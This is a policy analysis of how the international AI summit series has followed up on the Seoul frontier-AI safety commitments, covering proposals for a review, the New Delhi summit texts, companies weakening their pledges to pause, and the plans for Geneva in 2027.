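A stronger reply is that a review can help lawmakers write binding rules. Velasco and colleagues say the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on earlier summit commitments. If lawmakers knew which promises companies had kept voluntarily, they would have a better idea of which ones needed legal force. Binding agreements among the major powers were also not a practical alternative to reviews at the time. Bharadwaj reported that the United States used its statement in New Delhi to oppose any mechanism for the global governance of AI.

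A badly designed review could still do harm by encouraging vague commitments. It is much easier to show that a company crossed a precise published threshold than that it broke a promise to manage risks responsibly, which is almost impossible to prove. Signatories may also revise their frameworks, so if reviewers only compared conduct with the current wording, companies would have a reason to loosen it. Reviewers would also need to grade the promises themselves and compare each new framework with the previous one.

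### Paris under the Oxford-led design

Velasco and colleagues posted their memo on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit and too late to affect the programme. But suppose governments had adopted the design straight after Seoul.

The troika for Paris would have brought together South Korea, France and India, perhaps with Britain, which had co-hosted Seoul. Britain and South Korea could have pressed for a follow-up to the company commitments. But France wanted a wider agenda, and India did too, judging by the summit it held a year later. The troika alone might therefore not have changed much.

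The Track 1 committee would have made more difference. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, one of the series' original ambitions was to give leading companies a venue to present and improve their safety frameworks. A committee with its own agenda for advanced AI could have reserved time for that, whatever France did with the rest of the programme. CSIS reported that some side events at the actual summit covered the risks of frontier AI, including loss of human control. Track 1 would have moved at least part of that discussion into the official meeting.

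The November 2024 conference could have served as the interim meeting, with ministers present and an explicit instruction to track commitments. After the deadline, the secretariat could have given Track 1 members a list of the signatories that had published a framework, which would have taken a day or two to compile. Judging the frameworks' coverage or the companies' conduct would have required agreed criteria and access to company records, and the memo provides neither.

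France could also have kept even the simple list out of the summit's results, because Velasco and colleagues specify that "hosts retain final authority over their summit's deliverables". Even if Track 1 members had discussed the companies that missed the deadline, the final statement could have merely noted the voluntary commitments. The design also could not have made the United States support a critical text. Britain, which had wanted more on national security, might have signed a separate declaration on advanced AI, though this is a guess.

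The likely gain is an official discussion and an official list, which is more than Paris produced, though there is no guarantee that the public would see either. The memo does not propose that governments instruct the secretariat in advance to publish its list on the day of the deadline. If they had done so, the list would not have been a summit deliverable, and France would have had no say over it. Governments would have had to agree to this rule before they knew whose companies would be on the list.

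## New Delhi in 2026 and the preparations for Geneva in 2027

Governments adopted no such rule after Paris. They met again in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026, a year after the deadline. Several Seoul signatories still had no framework to show, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, an analysis by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The summit produced a declaration by governments and a new set of promises by companies, but neither reviewed the companies' earlier promises.

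### The New Delhi texts

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the declaration with a list of signatories: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. News reports from the days after the summit give slightly lower totals. The declaration has seven themes, including access to computing power, science, skills and energy use. Under each, the signatories "take note of" or "recognize" a voluntary product, such as a charter, a playbook or a platform for sharing what works.

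The New Delhi declaration does not mention frontier AI, the Seoul commitments or any earlier summit. The closest it comes to those commitments is a passage on "secure and trusted AI", where the signatories recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" without naming any. At Paris the leaders had at least noted that voluntary commitments existed. In the Carnegie India collection, Singh and colleagues counted references to "AI safety" in the four summit declarations and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 at Seoul, six at Paris and none at New Delhi. Word counts are a crude measure, though, since the Seoul declaration referred to AI safety often but left nobody in charge of checking the companies.

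Thirteen companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. At least seven of them had also signed the Seoul commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Others were Indian developers such as Sarvam AI. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes the two promises the companies made. They agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems, to help policymakers study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also agreed to do more to test their models in underrepresented languages and cultures.

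Both subjects deserve attention. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one of the benchmarks used to test models. But neither promise restricts what a company may build. IAPS called the new commitments a retreat from Seoul, and TIME found that they did not overtly mention the earlier summits' efforts on AI risks. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that people had discussed loss of control and other dangers in the corridors with greater urgency than ever, but none of this reached the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, however, took it as a good sign that companies had made any commitments at all.

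The New Delhi commitments work much as Seoul's did, but improve on them by adding a reporting channel. Companies are to publish their usage data by the next summit, in Geneva, just as the Seoul commitments were due by the Paris summit. *The Big Picture* (2026), an account of the New Delhi summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, says companies are expected to report progress through existing mechanisms such as the Hiroshima reporting framework, which grew out of a G7 process on AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the framework and publishes the reports that companies submit about their own practices. Reports submitted by 1 September 2026 will feed into its next analytical review, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* (2025).

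By June 2027 it should therefore be easy to see which companies have published usage data. The promise on languages will be harder to check, because "strengthening" tests could mean almost anything. Bhatia and colleagues worry that this promise could become a box-checking exercise. They want companies to publish detailed test results periodically. They also want separate tests run by outsiders whom the companies have not picked.

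### Why India chose impact

India had a serious case for its theme. The earlier summits had mostly dealt with how to develop and govern the most powerful models safely, and few countries build such models. As Singh and colleagues explain, India wanted to ask how AI can reach people poorly served by existing technology, and who controls the resources AI depends on. It also wanted the rules for AI, which the leading developers had so far influenced most, to meet the needs of developing countries.

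One practical result was the Global AI Impact Commons, a public collection of AI projects that have produced measurable benefits. Countries in the Global South often face similar problems, such as overstretched health systems, but they rarely learn from each other's projects in any organised way. The collection includes Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courtrooms that is now being tested in African countries with a similar common-law history.

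India also wanted investment. Its electronics minister said the country expected more than $200 billion for AI and related technology over the next two years. Some policymakers told Nolan that the New Delhi summit continued a shift from governance to commerce that had begun in Paris, and the event often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering.

The theme was also easy for the United States to accept. "We totally reject global governance of AI," the White House official Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi, as TIME reported. Yet both the United States and Britain endorsed the declaration, after refusing to sign the one in Paris. The Asia Group says that non-binding frameworks made it easier for such different countries to take part. That is probably right, but because the declaration required very little of governments, the long list of signatories is poor evidence of support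 for a review. A proposal to examine the promises of American companies would have been a much harder test of that support.

### The weakened promises to pause

Meanwhile, some companies were rewriting the promises that a review would have examined. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mostly on public policies, research, news reporting and company disclosures, plus a survey that five companies completed. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

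These grades do not measure compliance with the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the nine companies, never signed them, and each overall grade combines many subjects. All three companies that failed had ignored the survey, so part of their low marks may reflect missing information. The institute has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic risks, and several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights, arguing that customers of these companies can add the safety controls they need.

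According to Axios, the reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their promises to stop development when a system came close to a set level of danger. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". The finding bears directly on the commitments made in Seoul, and readers can check it, unlike a letter grade, by comparing the old and new versions of each policy.

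All four companies signed at Seoul, and in December 2025 METR still found conditions for halting development in each of their policies. This doesn't necessarily contradict the index reviewers, because a company can make a condition easier to satisfy without removing it. Some of the changes may also have come after METR's count.

Whether the four companies broke their Seoul commitments depends largely on the clause that lets them revise their approaches if they publish the changes and their reasons. In the text that AGORA archived, the clause refers to "the evolving state of the science" and covers "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)". Read literally, the clause covers even the promise in paragraph IV to stop in extreme cases, so a company could drop that promise, publish an explanation and still have followed the agreed procedure.

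There is a stricter reading. The clause allows companies to change how they reach the three outcomes, but the outcomes themselves stay the same, and the first is to manage severe risks effectively. A company that would not stop under any circumstances could hardly promise to keep its risks below a fixed limit. The clause also ties changes to the state of the science. Better tests, or new evidence that a danger is smaller than people thought, would clearly qualify as reasons. A rival's refusal to pause is a fact about competition, and it would not obviously qualify. (Google's framework of February 2025 had already made some of its safeguards depend partly on what other companies did.)

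The stricter reading is closer to how people understood the promise in May 2024, when Bengio welcomed it as a commitment to halt dangerous models. But the literal reading is not absurd, and the Seoul text gives nobody the authority to choose between them. A standing review would have had to choose a reading before judging any of the four companies, and then examine each company's stated reasons.

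### Calls to take stock

Several groups asked for better follow-up after New Delhi. The Global Network Initiative, which works on human rights in the technology sector, and the Centre for Communication Governance, at a law university in Delhi, had brought nearly 50 academics and civil society leaders from developing countries to the summit. In the Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva*, the two organisations called it "critical to evaluate progress made against past commitments", for accountability and to avoid redundancy. They also wanted clear information on how governments choose hosts and themes, and a public record of consultations and submissions.

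The proposal leaves open whose commitments to evaluate and who should evaluate them. A stocktake limited to governments' commitments would omit the Seoul commitments, which companies made.

Partnership on AI offered to do some of the work itself. Its pledge covers the commitments made at the first four summits, and the group wants to be able to state what participants agreed at each one and "exactly where we stand on implementation". It planned to discuss progress at two UN events in 2026 and hold regular calls to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts. The pledge includes no date for publishing an assessment and no method for judging companies. Partnership on AI also works closely with the industry, and staff from Microsoft and Google DeepMind spoke at its New Delhi event. Those contacts may help it get information, but they would make it awkward to criticize either company.

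In July 2026 Velasco and colleagues updated their proposals for the summit series, with Bengio among the 14 authors. They found that the series had grown in scale and participation but still relied on informal governance, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat. They again recommended two tracks and a more durable secretariat, along with coordinated agendas and separate technical meetings. They were concerned that wider public engagement could crowd out sustained work on frontier AI.

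Governments have made some progress on choosing hosts early. At New Delhi, Switzerland announced that it would host in 2027 and said it looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026). Switzerland had prepared its bid in close collaboration with India, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). India, Switzerland and the Emirates could therefore act as an informal version of the troika in the 2025 memo. Switzerland was not on the memo's suggested list of core members, so its selection shows that governments are still choosing hosts in their own way. Choosing hosts early makes planning easier but does not oblige any of them to put old commitments on the agenda.

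### What Switzerland has planned

The Swiss government set out its plans on 12 August 2026. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, director-general of the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate. She will help shape the summit's focus and recruit senior participants. Her appointment may encourage people who want a CERN-like institution to audit AI models, although the government has not linked it to that idea.

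The main event should cost about 6 million Swiss francs, and sponsors will pay part of this. The Swiss Federal Council has promised that sponsorship will not influence the agenda or the political results. That promise would be important if AI companies sponsored a summit that was reviewing their conduct.

Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, has described the summit's aims differently to different audiences. At a UN meeting in July, he said Switzerland wanted to stress participation by all countries and to connect rule-making with science and practical uses, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). At a business forum in Bern in September, he said the most important goal was to show that Switzerland is the best place to invest in AI projects. He expected the summit to succeed despite a rather small budget, according to Netzwoche's report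 on the speech, *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). France and India had also used their summits to attract investors.

The August plan covers new "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" that should last beyond the summit, but does not include a review of earlier commitments by companies or governments. A session on safety frameworks could fit under the second priority, although its wording concerns the *use* of AI, while the Seoul commitments mainly concern the companies that build it.

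The budget should not prevent a simple review, because Swiss officials could start from METR's public index.

Switzerland is also in a better political position than France was to publish an official list of signatories that have not released safety frameworks. None of the 20 Seoul signatories has its headquarters in Switzerland, so the list would not embarrass a Swiss company. Publishing it would be more awkward for the United Arab Emirates, the host in 2028, which is home to two signatories. G42 has published a framework, but the Technology Innovation Institute had not done so by December 2025.

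### Laws and other forums

A review could take place outside the summits. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026 and drew participants from more than 170 countries. Its second session is due in New York in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit. Unlike the summit series, the dialogue has near-universal membership and a schedule that does not depend on each host. But its task is to discuss how to govern AI, and it has no mandate to judge whether a particular company has kept a promise.

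The Hiroshima framework comes closer, since companies submit written reports that anyone can read. However, it was built around a separate G7 code of conduct, and companies describe their own performance. An outsider could compare a company's report with its safety framework, but would still need evidence from inside the company to know whether either was accurate.

Regulators have stronger tools. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to write a framework much like the one promised at Seoul and to send it to the EU's AI Office, along with reports on their most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The act scheduled the office's enforcement powers, including fines, to begin in August 2026. The office can therefore review companies'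 promises using documents that the public does not see. But it enforces European law, so a company that ignored the Seoul commitments while complying with the act would face no penalty from it.

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, most directly addresses the gap left at Seoul. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law is less strict about weakening a framework. A company that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which is close to what the Seoul text already called for.
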